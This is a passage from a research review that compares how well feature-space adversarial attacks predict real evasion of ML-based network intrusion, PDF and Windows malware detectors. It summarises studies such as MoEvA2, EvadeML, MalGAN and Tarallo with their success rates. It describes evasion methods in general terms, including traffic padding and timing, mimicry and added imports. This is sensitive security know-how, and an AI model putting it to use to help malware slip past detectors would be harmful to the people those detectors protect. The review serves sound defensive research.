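Invalid vectors count as failures in the valid columns, a convention that the same group kept in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024).

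Obeying 360 relationships between features did not reduce MoEvA2's success against the botnet network. On phishing addresses, obeying the constraints reduced its success by 0.17 percentage points, and it still succeeded almost three times as often as an older, unconstrained attack (31.89% against 11.25%). Constraints can't make an attacker's task easier, so the older attack must have searched badly. Subtracting the constrained rate from the unconstrained one to measure the effect of the constraints would therefore give a negative number.

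MoEvA2 found valid evasions of the botnet forest for only 5.41% of records, but the validity constraints aren't the main reason, since it evaded the forest on only 7.62% even when validity didn't count. Either the forest is robust to small changes of any kind or the search works poorly against it. On the same traffic and under the same rules, MoEvA2 succeeded every time against the neural network, which was equally accurate on clean data (AUC 0.99).

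The constraints seem to reduce success much only on Windows malware, where it falls from 100% to 39.30%. Some of that fall may come from the cap on the size of changes, which the paper includes in its definition of a valid result but apparently not in its count of fooled models. The constraints also include only seven relationships between features, while the version of this data that Dyrmishi and colleagues used has 24,222 features. In their tests, MoEvA2 mainly changed the features that record how often each byte value occurs, probably because few constraints apply to them. The share of malware that could evade detection and still work may therefore be well below 39.30%.

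A constrained attack's failure is weak evidence that no valid evasions exist. Simonetto and colleagues also built C-PGD, which follows gradients like PGD but subtracts the penalties from the quantity it maximises. On the botnet network, with the same 360 relationships to satisfy, C-PGD never found a valid vector, while MoEvA2 found a valid evasion for each of the 389 records. The team attributes C-PGD's failure to hundreds of penalties pulling the search in conflicting directions.

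The same paper tests a defence that constrains the search without limiting the traffic a real attacker can send. The defence adds features that each record whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average, and an adversarial vector must keep each new feature consistent with the two old ones. After retraining with these features, MoEvA2's success against the botnet network fell from 100% to 0%, while its success against the botnet forest rose slightly, from 5.41% to 6.63%. The defender computes the new features from the old ones, so they are automatically correct for any traffic an attacker sends. The added constraint therefore excludes no real traffic, and the drop against the network must come from the retrained model or from the search getting stuck.

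More computing time can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) proposes CAP, which gives each rule its own weight and raises that weight while the rule remains broken. The paper compares CAP with PGD and MoEvA2 under the same limit, counting a success only if the vector is valid and fools the model. The larger search has about twice as many rounds as the smaller one, and for MoEvA2 also ten times as many candidates per round.

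| Data | PGD (%) | MoEvA2, smaller search (%) | MoEvA2, larger search (%) | CAP, larger search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 2.2 | 63.4 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| Medical device traffic | 12.6 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Water distribution plant | 1.0 | 3.8 | 28.0 | 28.8 |

On the intrusion data, filtering PGD's output for validity would suggest that about 2.2% of samples have a valid adversarial version. A thorough MoEvA2 search finds one for about 95%, and a smaller search under the same constraints finds one for 63.4%. The table doesn't give PGD's success without the validity requirement, so it can't show how much the constraints themselves reduce success.

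The paper's tests of universal attacks, which apply one fixed change to every sample, started from normal samples, so a success there is a false alarm rather than malware getting through. Requiring a single fixed change lowered CAP's success on the intrusion data to 58.3%, from 94.4% when it could tailor the change to each sample.

The rules for the two water plants have a related problem. The team looked for a weighted sum of sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation, then required altered samples to keep it low. But in the test data, the sum during attacks averages about 17 times its normal value at the treatment plant and 24 times at the distribution plant. Those readings occurred, so the rule describes normal behaviour rather than what is possible. An attacker who wants to disrupt the plant may have to break the rule.

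### A large drop that is hard to interpret

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) reports much bigger differences between unconstrained and restricted attacks. Its method changes only features that are weakly correlated with the rest, such as 16 of the 39 in the UNSW-NB15 intrusion dataset. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. At each step, the attack slightly changes the chosen features, and the model then moves the record back towards ordinary traffic.

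For a network with one hidden layer, the accuracies with PGD as the underlying attack were these:

| Dataset | No attack (%) | Ordinary PGD (%) | PGD inside NetDiffuser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 89.12 | 16.43 | 67.48 |
| CICIDS2017 | 95.30 | 5.59 | 71.98 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 99.77 | 1.27 | 70.51 |

Ordinary PGD lowered this network's accuracy by 73 to 99 points, while the restricted version lowered it by 22 to 29. The drop from ordinary PGD was more than three times as large on every dataset. Across all four networks and three datasets in the paper, the ratio between the two drops ranges from about 2.5 to 16. Accuracy here covers harmless as well as malicious traffic, so these figures can't be converted directly into evasion rates.

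The whole drop can't be credited to domain constraints, because NetDiffuser both gives the attacker fewer features and makes every record look more typical. Weak correlation is also a poor stand-in for the attacker's actual limits. One of the paper's examples of a suitable feature is the size of the smallest packet coming back from the other side, which an attacker often can't set. Another is the size of the smallest outgoing packet. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changing it can affect the average packet length, so features can be weakly correlated and still limit each other's values.

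The paper's headline result is the opposite, with NetDiffuser's attack success rate up to 29.93 points higher than that of ordinary attacks. This is because the paper measures success as the share of accuracy lost after a separate filter has tried to remove adversarial examples. On UNSW-NB15, the filter raised the single-layer network's accuracy under FGSM from 16.43% to 62.23%. Under NetDiffuser's version of FGSM, it lowered accuracy from 65.71% to 46.84%, presumably by removing many records that the network had classified correctly. The resulting success rates are 30.18% and 47.45%. These rates help judge the filter, but they don't show that restricted attacks fool the detector more often.

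### What the high-survival cases share

Where constraints barely mattered, the model relied heavily on a few features that the attack could change a lot without breaking a rule. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that in the Neris examples, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD also made small changes to every other feature it was allowed to modify, which made its vectors invalid. Those changes were not needed for evasion, since FENCE changed only two features substantially.

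Bytes sent is a convenient feature for an attacker to change, because they can always send more. The rules require packet counts and durations to rise accordingly, but they don't prevent the increase. The IRC label and the file-access count served the same purpose on NSL-KDD, though an attacker may not be free to choose them. Most rules in these studies test whether the feature values are consistent with each other. Far fewer test whether the attack still achieves its purpose, and those would be harder to satisfy.

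The evidence for high survival is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. The FENCE results on Neris and MoEvA2's 100% success against the botnet-detection network come from the same CTU-13 collection and use the same style of features, so they are closer to one finding than to three. FENCE can at least convert the feature vector back into a list of extra connections. Chernikova and Oprea describe the log entries those connections would leave but did not send the packets.

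## What changes when an attacker has to send real network traffic?

Attacks that alter real traffic still evade many intrusion detectors in laboratory tests, sometimes more than 90% of the time. The studies that measured this did not publish feature-space evasion rates for the same detectors, so they can't show how much evasion drops when the attacker has to send real traffic. In these studies, success depended heavily on how much the attacker could see, and a network attacker usually sees little.

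### Why a valid flow record is not yet an attack

A flow record summarises packets from both ends of a connection, and the attacker usually controls only one end. An attacker can influence the size and timing of a web server's replies by sending different requests, but can't choose them. Botnets are a partial exception, because the same person may control both the infected machine and the server it reports to.

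Attackers can't freely adjust their own packets either. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies how to disguise traffic from censors' classifiers, and allows only padding and delay. Shrinking a packet can change how the connection behaves, and a relay can't forward a packet before it arrives. Padding also has side effects, because it can raise both maximum packet length and total length sent, the two features that *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) gives as examples.

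The altered traffic must also still do harm. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 98 publications, illustrate this with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In their example, the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds, and the original attack leaves 20 to 30 seconds between packets. Three altered records might all fool a detector:

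| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | Working attack |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | Possible flow, but the server closes the connection |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | Impossible flow |

The record with the 32-second gap breaks no protocol rule, but the attack fails because the victim's server is set to wait less than 32 seconds. It would work against a server that waited 60 seconds. A researcher who has only the flow records can't know how long the server waits.

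Vitorino and colleagues conclude that existing methods already took validity into account, but that researchers must also make sure each flow can still serve its type of attack. Of the 26 attack methods they compare, only five could potentially respect network constraints. Two come from image recognition and qualify because they change few features, though Vitorino and colleagues expect them to produce mostly harmless or impossible flows. All five edit feature values, so none shows that an attacker could send traffic with those values.

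### What the attacker can see

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, divide an attacker's knowledge and abilities into five "powers":

- Training data: reading or changing the examples the detector learned from. This is unlikely, because the data sits on a well-protected machine or with an outside vendor.
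- Feature set: knowing which numbers the detector computes. Partial knowledge is realistic because many detectors use similar features, but complete knowledge is hard to get.
- Detection model: knowing the model's internal settings, which is also unlikely.
- Oracle: finding out how the detector classified particular traffic.
- Manipulation depth: changing the traffic itself, or only the feature values. To edit features directly, an attacker would have to take over the component that computes them.

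Attackers can see a detector's decisions less often than many experiments assume. An intrusion detector normally sends its alerts to a security team, so the attacker doesn't learn which connections it flagged. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions: the detector may block traffic automatically, the attacker may get into the detector's logs, or the organisation may use a commercial product that the attacker can buy and test privately. Each test on the live network also adds suspicious traffic that other defences may detect.

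In their view, the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. They classified the attacks published up to March 2021 in a table with 38 entries, and some papers have more than one entry. Four entries are for attacks that tamper with training data, and only five are for attacks that change traffic.

Only one of the 38 meets all four conditions. This 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward targeted detectors trained on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of traffic from a large test network. It reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%, so about 30% of the malicious traffic the detectors had caught now got through. Another of the five, an attack on botnet detectors, evaded detection almost 80% of the time but needed dozens of queries to the detector. The attacks had different targets, so the difference between 30%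 and 80% doesn't measure how much feedback from the detector helps.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The table lists a 2019 attack by Hashemi, Cusack and Keller under feature space, but *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as changing traffic. The table also lists Han's own attack as using hundreds of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 draft with a different title, but in the published version the attacker needs no output from the detector. By that description, the versions of Han's attack in which the attacker has incomplete knowledge of the features would probably meet the conditions too.

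One or two more qualifying attacks would hardly change the overall finding. But Apruzzese and colleagues assessed each attack's assumptions without rerunning any of the attacks, so their review can't show how much less successful the other attacks would be under realistic conditions.

### Evasion rates with altered traffic

In three studies of intrusion detection, researchers altered attack traffic, recomputed the features with the detector's usual software, and measured how much of the traffic went undetected. Han and colleagues used six recorded attacks. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested 12 attacks and sent the altered packets through a real network card. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* changed only the timing of packets in recordings from industrial networks.

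| Study | Detectors | Evasion by editing features | Evasion with altered traffic | Did the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Kitsune | Not measured | 56% to 99%, by attack | Replayed, but outcome confirmed for only two attacks |
| Liu and colleagues | Six, including Kitsune | Not measured | 92% to 99%, average for each detector | Checked only the sending rate of two flooding attacks |
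| *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* | Random forest, neural network, XGBoost | Higher for one attack type, but no figure | 0% to 96%, by attack type and model | Not tested |

No row has a number for both feature-space and real-traffic evasion, so the drop between them can't be computed for any of these detectors. Han and colleagues left feature-space attacks out of their comparison because those attacks produce no traffic. Their own method first generates target feature vectors, then searches for traffic close to them. Running those vectors through the detector would have given a feature-space evasion rate.

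Their main target, Kitsune, learns what normal traffic looks like and scores each packet by how unusual it is. They varied how many of Kitsune's features the attacker knew, with these evasion rates:

| Attack | No features known (%) | Half known (%) | All known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 83.46 | 98.77 | 99.42 |
| Fuzzing | 82.68 | 98.64 | 98.69 |
| SSDP flood | 53.19 | 68.79 | 78.53 |
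| Port scan | 35.56 | 72.72 | 97.66 |
| Password guessing | 49.50 | 52.43 | 71.81 |
| Distributed flood | 33.06 | 41.22 | 55.94 |

Knowing all the features nearly tripled the attacker's success for the port scan but added only 16 points for the botnet. A study that gives the attacker the full feature list could therefore overstate realistic success by a lot or very little, even if it uses only real packets.

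These rates are per packet, not per attack. The botnet test had 8,079 malicious packets, so at an evasion rate of 99.42% the detector still flags about 47 of them. Whether those alerts expose the attacker depends on how the security team handles them.

The choice of features mattered as much as the attacker's knowledge of them. Kitsune's model missed 99.42% of the botnet traffic with its usual per-packet features, but only 38.89% with summaries of whole flows. For a support vector machine, the same switch raised the miss rate from 40.31% to 84.62%. Han and colleagues conclude that flow features are slightly more robust, but because the differences are large and in both directions, the results are better evidence about particular combinations of model and features than about flow features in general.

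To check that the attacks still worked, the team replayed the original and altered traffic on virtual machines. The botnet still found the same eight open devices, and the port scan found the same three open ports, but the botnet took 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8 and the scan took 27 seconds instead of 6.6. For the other four attacks, the team couldn't observe the effect on the victim, so they counted actions such as password attempts, or measured bandwidth. The two floods lost 36% and 39% of their bandwidth. They may have become too weak to overwhelm their targets, so some of the attacks counted as evading detection may have failed.

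Even this partial check is unusual. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states that existing problem-space attacks in this field have not been evaluated for whether their malicious function survives. Han's replay is a counterexample, but the criticism holds for most of the 12 attacks that Liu and colleagues tested. They show that two floods kept almost the same bandwidth, and for the rest they rely on the method's design to preserve the malicious function.

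Their higher success rates are for an attacker with an advantage that Apruzzese and colleagues consider hard to get. The attacker first sends harmless probes with the same sizes and timing as the planned attack and watches for replies, which reveals what the detector lets through. This works only if the detector automatically blocks what it flags.

The attack on a detector called NetBeacon reached an average of 35.6% of its final success rate with 200 probes and 88.9% with 1,000. When 5% of the answers were wrong, success fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points, so the method tolerates some bad feedback. Liu and colleagues argue that this many probes would not set off ordinary scan alarms. That seems plausible for a busy public server, but avoiding those alarms doesn't help against a detector that only raises alerts.

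The success rate in this study is the share of all malicious flows that go undetected, including any the detector would have missed without the attack. Those flows probably account for little of the success rate, since random timing changes got only 11% to 22% of flows past the detector on average.

Liu and colleagues also ran Han's method, which gets no feedback. Its average success was between 27% and 58% on the five detectors whose features it had not been designed around. On Kitsune, whose features it had been designed around, its success was about 80%, judging by the reported margin between the two methods. The detectors differ in other ways too, but the higher success on Kitsune fits Han's own results.

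### A comparison without the key number

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* comes closest to measuring both spaces. Its detectors summarise each flow in two-second windows using five features, and the attack shifts packets by up to a second so that some land in a neighbouring window. The attack had almost no effect on floods in the ToN-IoT dataset. It succeeded against 79% to 96% of the windows that the three models had detected for slow connection-exhaustion attacks in the DataSense dataset. Part of that success comes from windows that the attack emptied, which left the detector nothing to classify.

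For backdoor traffic in ToN-IoT, the team also ran an attack that edits the five features directly and queries the detector. They report that it did substantially better than the timing attack at every setting, but give no figure. The timing attack reached 22.5% against the random forest, so the gap there can't exceed 77.5 percentage points. Even an exact figure would combine the effect of editing features directly with the effect of querying the detector, since the feature-space attack made 29,120 queries and the timing attack made none.

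The team also checked whether the features in each window were arithmetically consistent, such as whether the duration fitted the number of packets and the gaps between them. Roughly 44% to 67% of windows from the feature-editing attacks failed, but so did up to 47.7% of windows from the timing attack on ransomware traffic. On some DataSense categories, the timing attack's windows failed at least as often as those from the feature-editing attacks. The software computed the timing attack's features from actual lists of packets, so they can't be arithmetically impossible. The check must therefore be rejecting some traffic that could exist, and it may also overstate the failure rate for the feature-editing attacks.

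### Changing packets before the rest have arrived

Han and colleagues altered complete recordings, but in a live connection an attacker has to send each packet before knowing what the other end will do next. Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters for classifiers that identify an application from its first 30 packets. These classifiers are censorship tools rather than intrusion detectors, and the evader has a cooperating relay at the far end, so it can change traffic in both directions. They compared an evader that sees all 30 packets before changing any with one that sees only the packets so far and can't revise a packet after sending it.

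| Data | Goal | Whole sequence visible (%) | Only past packets visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VANT (VPN traffic) | Pass as one chosen application | 82.0 | 33.2 |
| VANT (VPN traffic) | Any wrong label | 90.1 | 56.3 |
| UTMobileNet (mobile traffic) | Pass as one chosen application | 81.8 | 5.6 |
| UTMobileNet (mobile traffic) | Any wrong label | 89.7 | 41.9 |

Evading an intrusion detector that only separates harmless from malicious traffic is probably closer to getting any wrong label than to passing as a chosen application. When any wrong label counts as success, results from attacks that saw the whole sequence overstated live success by a factor of 1.6 on one dataset and 2.1 on the other. The live figures average over decisions made after 5 to 30 packets, but the averaging explains little of the gap. On VANT, the best live result for passing as a chosen application was 37.9%, less than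 half the 82.0% reached with the whole sequence.

An older method, BAP, applies the same changes whatever the flow looks like, so hiding future packets does not make it less effective. On VANT, its success rate at passing as a chosen application was, as expected, almost the same in both settings, at 18.5% in the first and 18.6% after 30 packets in the second. On UTMobileNet, it fell from 22.2% to an average of 4.1%. Something else must have made the second test harder there, perhaps the tighter limits on BAP's changes, so the fall from 81.8% to 5.6% may overstate the effect of hiding future packets.

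Sending the packets over a network reduced success much less. Wu and colleagues replayed 200 VANT flows, altered with the whole sequence visible, through a simulated network. Success fell by about 1.5 points where the disguise relied mainly on packet size and about 3 points where it relied on timing, which the network disturbs slightly. After replay, 80.1% of the altered flows still passed as the chosen application, compared with 3.2% of unaltered flows.

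Replay is an easier test than a live attack, though. The packets follow a recording, so no server can respond differently or close the connection when a packet arrives late.

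## How well do feature-space attacks predict evasion by real PDF and Windows malware?

Feature-space attacks on PDF and Windows malware detectors predict real evasion inconsistently. One attack worked well on feature vectors but had almost no effect once researchers built the PDF files. Another, against detectors that watch Windows programs run, succeeded about 99% of the time on feature vectors and up to 99% of the time on real programs. The attacks that also worked well on real files accounted for how building or running a file changes its features.

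### One PDF detector, attacked in both spaces

PDFrate is an online service that checks whether PDF files are malicious. Its model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, and a file's score is the percentage of trees that classify it as malicious. The model uses 202 features, such as the file's size and the number of fonts.

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, reproduced the 135 features that PDFrate's designers had documented. They wrote software that can change 68 of them in a real file, though it can raise but not lower 33 of those. The software adds material that PDF readers ignore, so the malware should work as before. To check this, they submitted the malicious files to the analysis service Wepawet before and after modification and found every exploit still worked.

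PDFrate's designers had already tested one attack on their own detector. It replaces a malicious file's values for the classifier's most important features with random values typical of harmless files. They ran the attack only in feature space, where it severely reduced the detector's accuracy.

Šrndić and Laskov repeated this attack on their own copy of the classifier, changing between one and ten features. It did slightly more damage on feature vectors than the designers had reported, but was largely ineffective on files. Changing one or two features in a file had some effect, but trying to change more did not help the attacker.

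This is partly because the software could change only five of the ten features. All five were counts that it could only raise, and two of them counted JavaScript. Few harmless PDFs contain JavaScript, so a malicious file would usually need a lower JavaScript count to look harmless.

The other part is that PDFrate's features depend on one another. Šrndić and Laskov show this with one file from a different attack. These are some of the values that the attack asked for and the values in the file they built:

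| Feature | Original file | Value the attack asked for | File as built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| JavaScript count | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| End-of-object markers | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| Relative position of the first form keyword | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The attack called for an author's name that contained eleven characters of various kinds but had a length of zero, which is impossible. It didn't alter the position of the form keyword, but the position changed anyway because the file had grown to almost ten times its original size.

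According to the paper, these unintended changes steered the files "towards the benign class". That wording must be a mistake, since such a change would have helped the attack.

The attack failed on real files partly because of the limits of this particular software. Šrndić and Laskov chose not to change more features because that would have required delicate edits to the file's structure and been more likely to break the malware. A more determined attacker might accept that risk, so the experiment doesn't rule out the random-value attack on real PDFs. Still, the designers' feature-space result was a poor guide to what an attacker with a reasonable tool could do.

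### The same software did evade PDFrate

Šrndić and Laskov also attacked the live PDFrate service with 100 malicious files from its own training data, all but three of which had scored 100% before the attack. They used a mimicry attack, which copies as many feature values as it can from a harmless file. In a second attack, they trained a substitute classifier and used its gradient to move feature values towards ones that the substitute classifies as harmless and that are common in harmless files.

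Both methods choose a feature vector and then build a file whose features match it as closely as possible. The median score of the built files fell to between 28% and 42% for mimicry and to between 29% and 34% for the other method, depending on how much the attacker knew about PDFrate. PDFrate's designers didn't set a threshold for calling a file malicious, but with a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have evaded detection in five of the six tests.

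One likely reason these attacks still worked on real files, when the random-value attack didn't, is that they change dozens of features, so it matters less if some end up with the wrong value. Mimicry has another advantage because the attacker builds 30 versions of each file, each imitating a different harmless PDF, scores them all on a local classifier and submits only the best. The scores already reflect any unintended changes caused by linked features, so the attacker can discard the versions those changes hurt most.

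The study also compares predicted and actual scores. The attacker trained a copy of PDFrate's classifier on a substitute collection of PDFs, and the copy gave the mimicry files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. The attacker's prediction was therefore far too optimistic, but linked features can't be the cause, because both classifiers scored finished files.

The difference came from the training data. When the attacker used PDFrate's training data instead, the copy's median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%. The copy used only 135 of PDFrate's 202 features, so missing a third of them hardly affected the prediction.

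### A stronger attack on four PDF detectors

Adding content is a fairly weak way to attack a PDF detector. EvadeML can also delete and swap the objects that make up a PDF. Like MoEvA2, it searches with a genetic algorithm, but it alters real files instead of feature vectors. It guides the search with the detector's score and a sandbox, an isolated machine that opens each file and checks whether it still behaves maliciously.

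*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests EvadeML against four detectors. Two of them, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, use features based on how the objects in a PDF refer to one another. The other two are versions of PDFrate that use the 135 documented features and replace its random forest with a support vector machine. One version keeps the numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

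The team started from 100 malicious files and allowed up to 20 generations of 48 variants for each. A file counted as an evasion only if the detector classified it as harmless and the sandbox still detected malicious behaviour. The last column shows how much a feature-space attack with a perfect success rate would overstate EvadeML's result.

| Detector | Features | Files EvadeML failed on (%) | EvadeML's success (%) | Largest possible overstatement |
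|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 yes-or-no | 16 | 84 | 16 points |
| Hidost | 961 yes-or-no | 2 | 98 | 2 points |
| PDFrate, numerical | 135 numerical | 2 | 98 | 2 points |
| PDFrate, binary | 135 yes-or-no | 100 | 0 | 100 points |

Tong and colleagues don't report how often a feature-space attack evaded these four detectors, so the actual overstatement is unknown. For Hidost and numerical PDFrate, it can be at most two percentage points, because 98% of the malicious PDFs could be made to evade them.

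These files were favourable to test, though, because they came from a set of 500 that earlier researchers had chosen from 10,980 malicious PDFs for behaviour the sandbox could reliably recognise. The sandbox might have failed to recognise the behaviour of other files, either from the start or after small changes.

EvadeML's 84% success rate against SL2013 corrects the 100% reported in the original EvadeML study. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in EvadeML's feature extraction, which had scored files using the wrong feature vectors. EvadeML is a problem-space attack because it changes real files, so the bug shows that tests of such attacks can also overstate success if they compute features incorrectly.

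### Did a feature-space attack evade binary PDFrate?

EvadeML failed on all 100 files against the binary version of PDFrate. If a feature-space attack could evade the same detector, its success rate would therefore seem to be entirely overstated. The paper doesn't give a feature-space evasion rate for this detector, but it contains indirect evidence that such evasions existed.

As part of a test of defences, the team retrained each detector on the output of a feature-space attack. Starting from a malicious vector x₀, the attack looks for the vector x that minimises this quantity:

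f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²

f(x) is again the detector's score, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises changes. After each round, the team added the resulting vectors to the training data and retrained the detector. The procedure stopped after a fixed number of rounds or when the attack found no new evasions.

Binary PDFrate needed several rounds before the process settled. The attack probably found some evasions at the start, since otherwise there would have been little reason to continue. This isn't certain, because the paper also describes the team adding every new vector, which could include vectors the detector still caught. We also can't tell from the number of rounds how many malicious vectors could evade detection.

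Another test in the paper gives stronger evidence that testing detectors with feature vectors and testing them with EvadeML's files can lead to opposite conclusions. The team ran MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, on binary PDFrate and on versions of SL2013 and Hidost that they had retrained to resist EvadeML. EvadeML succeeded on at most 4% of files against any of the three detectors. MalGAN completely evaded most of them, but the team applied it to feature vectors and built no PDFs.

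EvadeML's 0% success rate against binary PDFrate doesn't mean that feature-space results for this detector were entirely overstated, because other attacks with real files did better. Tong and colleagues improved the mimicry attack by having it imitate the 30 PDFs that the detector scored as most harmless and by using only files that still showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox, and this version evaded binary PDFrate in some cases.

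EvadeML may have failed because its genetic algorithm works by building on small improvements in the detector's score. With numerical features, each extra font or page can shift the score slightly. With yes-or-no features, only the first font or page makes a difference, so most changes to a file leave its score unchanged. Mimicry copies many features at once, so it doesn't need small improvements to build on. Tong and colleagues describe the detector's resistance as a surprise and don't test this explanation.

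### Windows malware that existed only as vectors

Ling and colleagues say that altered Windows malware still works only if the file follows the Windows executable format, runs, and does the same harm as the original. A feature-space attack that produces no file can't be tested on any of these conditions.

MalGAN, the attack that Tong's team borrowed, originally targeted Windows malware detectors. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. They described each program with 160 yes-or-no features that record which operating system functions it uses.

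MalGAN trains two neural networks together. One, the generator, proposes features to switch on. The other learns to imitate the target detector from its decisions, and so shows the generator which proposals would lower the malicious score. If m is the malware's vector and o is the proposal, the result is:

m′ = m OR o

A feature is on in m′ if it is on in either m or o, so the attack never switches a feature off. Hu and Tan chose this rule to avoid breaking the malware.

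Six detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the unaltered test malware. After the attack, none caught more than 0.19%. When the attacker and the detector were trained on separate sets of programs, the highest detection rate after the attack was 2.11%.

These rates depend heavily on the search method, as they did for network data. Hu and Tan also adapted an older attack that changes one feature at a time. They kept the same features, type of detector and rule against removing anything, and a random forest still caught about 91% of the resulting vectors.

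Hu and Tan built no programs, so their figures can't be compared with a real evasion rate. Later researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) notes that MalGAN has no technique for turning its vectors back into programs. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objects that the attacker must know the detector's complete set of features. Tong and colleagues didn't build files with MalGAN either, but they count it as a realizable attack because adding features to a file is not difficult.

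Their argument is reasonable for a detector that reads only the list of functions named in a file, since an attacker can add names to the list without changing the malware's own code. It is weaker for a detector that also reads the file's size or layout, which the added names would change. It fails for a detector that records what a program does when it runs, because naming a function doesn't make the program call it.

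Hu and Tan are not entirely clear about which kind of feature they used. They set a feature to 1 if the program "calls" the function, but they discuss the names listed in the file when they explain how an attacker could discover the features.

MalGAN also has no limit on how many features it can add. Its generator's objective rewards only a low malicious score, so adding more functions carries no penalty. A program that names most of the 160 functions could exist, but it might look strange to an analyst or to a detector that uses other features.

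MalGAN's success doesn't carry over reliably even to other feature spaces. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reran the attack with Hu and Tan's architecture. The attack achieved no evasion against one model trained on Drebin, the Android dataset, and 77% evasion on another dataset, APDS. Nobody built any malware in these tests either. The range from 0% to almost 100% comes entirely from changing the data and the target model.

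Reported evasion rates are lower for attacks on actual Windows files than for Hu and Tan's MalGAN. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* cites an average of 73.24% for an attack on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and up to 57% for an attack on a detector built from decision trees. The detectors and permitted changes differ from those in MalGAN's tests, so the gap doesn't measure how much feature-space results overstate realizable success.

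### Real files, but different detectors

In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) extended the idea behind MalGAN and built actual programs. They trained a detector on 3,799 Windows files, 678 of them malware, using 2,713 yes-or-no features that record which system functions each file lists for import. Like MalGAN, their attack only adds functions, but it can add only up to a fixed number. It is also designed to make the malware resemble a particular kind of harmless software, such as office programs or security tools.

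In feature space, adding 20 functions cut the detector's malware detection rate from 87.5% to 30%, so at least 66% of the malware it had originally caught evaded detection. Of the samples that got through, 99% ended up in the intended category of harmless software.

The team then submitted real altered files to VirusTotal, which checks each file with nearly 70 antivirus engines. The number of engines that flagged a file fell by an average of 54.5%, so the changes can affect commercial products, which the team had not used to design the attack.

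The 66% is the share of malicious files that one detector stops catching, whereas the 54.5% is a reduction in the number of engines that flag a file. If 50 engines flagged a file before the attack, a 54.5% reduction would leave about 23 still flagging it. A reduction of this size could therefore occur even if no file in the test evaded all the engines.

Commercial engines may also use many features besides imported functions, and some check for fixed signatures. The edit could change an engine's verdict by disrupting a signature, even if the added functions themselves had no effect. To measure how much the feature-space results overstate realizable success, the team would need to extract features from the altered files and run them through their own detector.

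Dautartas and colleagues rely on the attack's design to keep the malware working, since it leaves the existing imports in place. This is a sensible precaution, but VirusTotal's verdicts can't confirm that the modified files still work, because an engine may also classify broken malware as harmless.

### A Windows attack measured in both spaces

Some detectors extract features from a program as it runs, and the program may behave differently each time. The same file z can therefore produce many feature vectors instead of a single φ(z), a problem the PDF studies didn't have.

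Suppose a piece of malware reaches its control server in seven runs out of ten and takes a different path in the other three. An attack designed around the first behaviour might evade detection on those seven runs and fail on the rest. A feature-space attack based on one recorded run would count as a complete success. The feature vector from every run is realizable, but the attacker can't be sure which one the detector will receive.

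*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacks two neural networks that classify programs by the sequence of system functions they call in a sandbox. The paper criticises earlier attacks on behavioural detectors for measuring success only in feature space. In its preliminary experiments, attacking the classifier on one recorded run was not enough to evade the whole detection system.

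Their attack adds calls to the sequence without removing any. Because the malware's behaviour varies between runs, they run it several times before choosing the changes. In one version, they work from the longest recorded sequence. In the other, they look for changes that evade detection across several recordings at once. They then modify the program, run it several more times in the sandbox and give the new recordings to the detector.

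The attack succeeded 99% of the time in feature space, adding an average of 27 calls. With the modified programs, it succeeded up to 99% of the time, so in the best case the success rate barely fell.

The function check lowers that figure somewhat, because the modified malware kept its original behaviour in only 89% of cases. If the 89% and the 99% refer to the same programs, between 88% and 89% of them both evaded detection and behaved as before. The feature-space rate would then overstate working evasion by 10 to 11 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.1.

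That estimate uses the best result with real programs, so the overstatement may be larger in other settings. The estimate could also be slightly too high, because even unaltered malware can behave differently from one run to the next, which may account for some of the 11% that appeared to change.

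## Can a real attack be stronger than the feature-space attack predicted?

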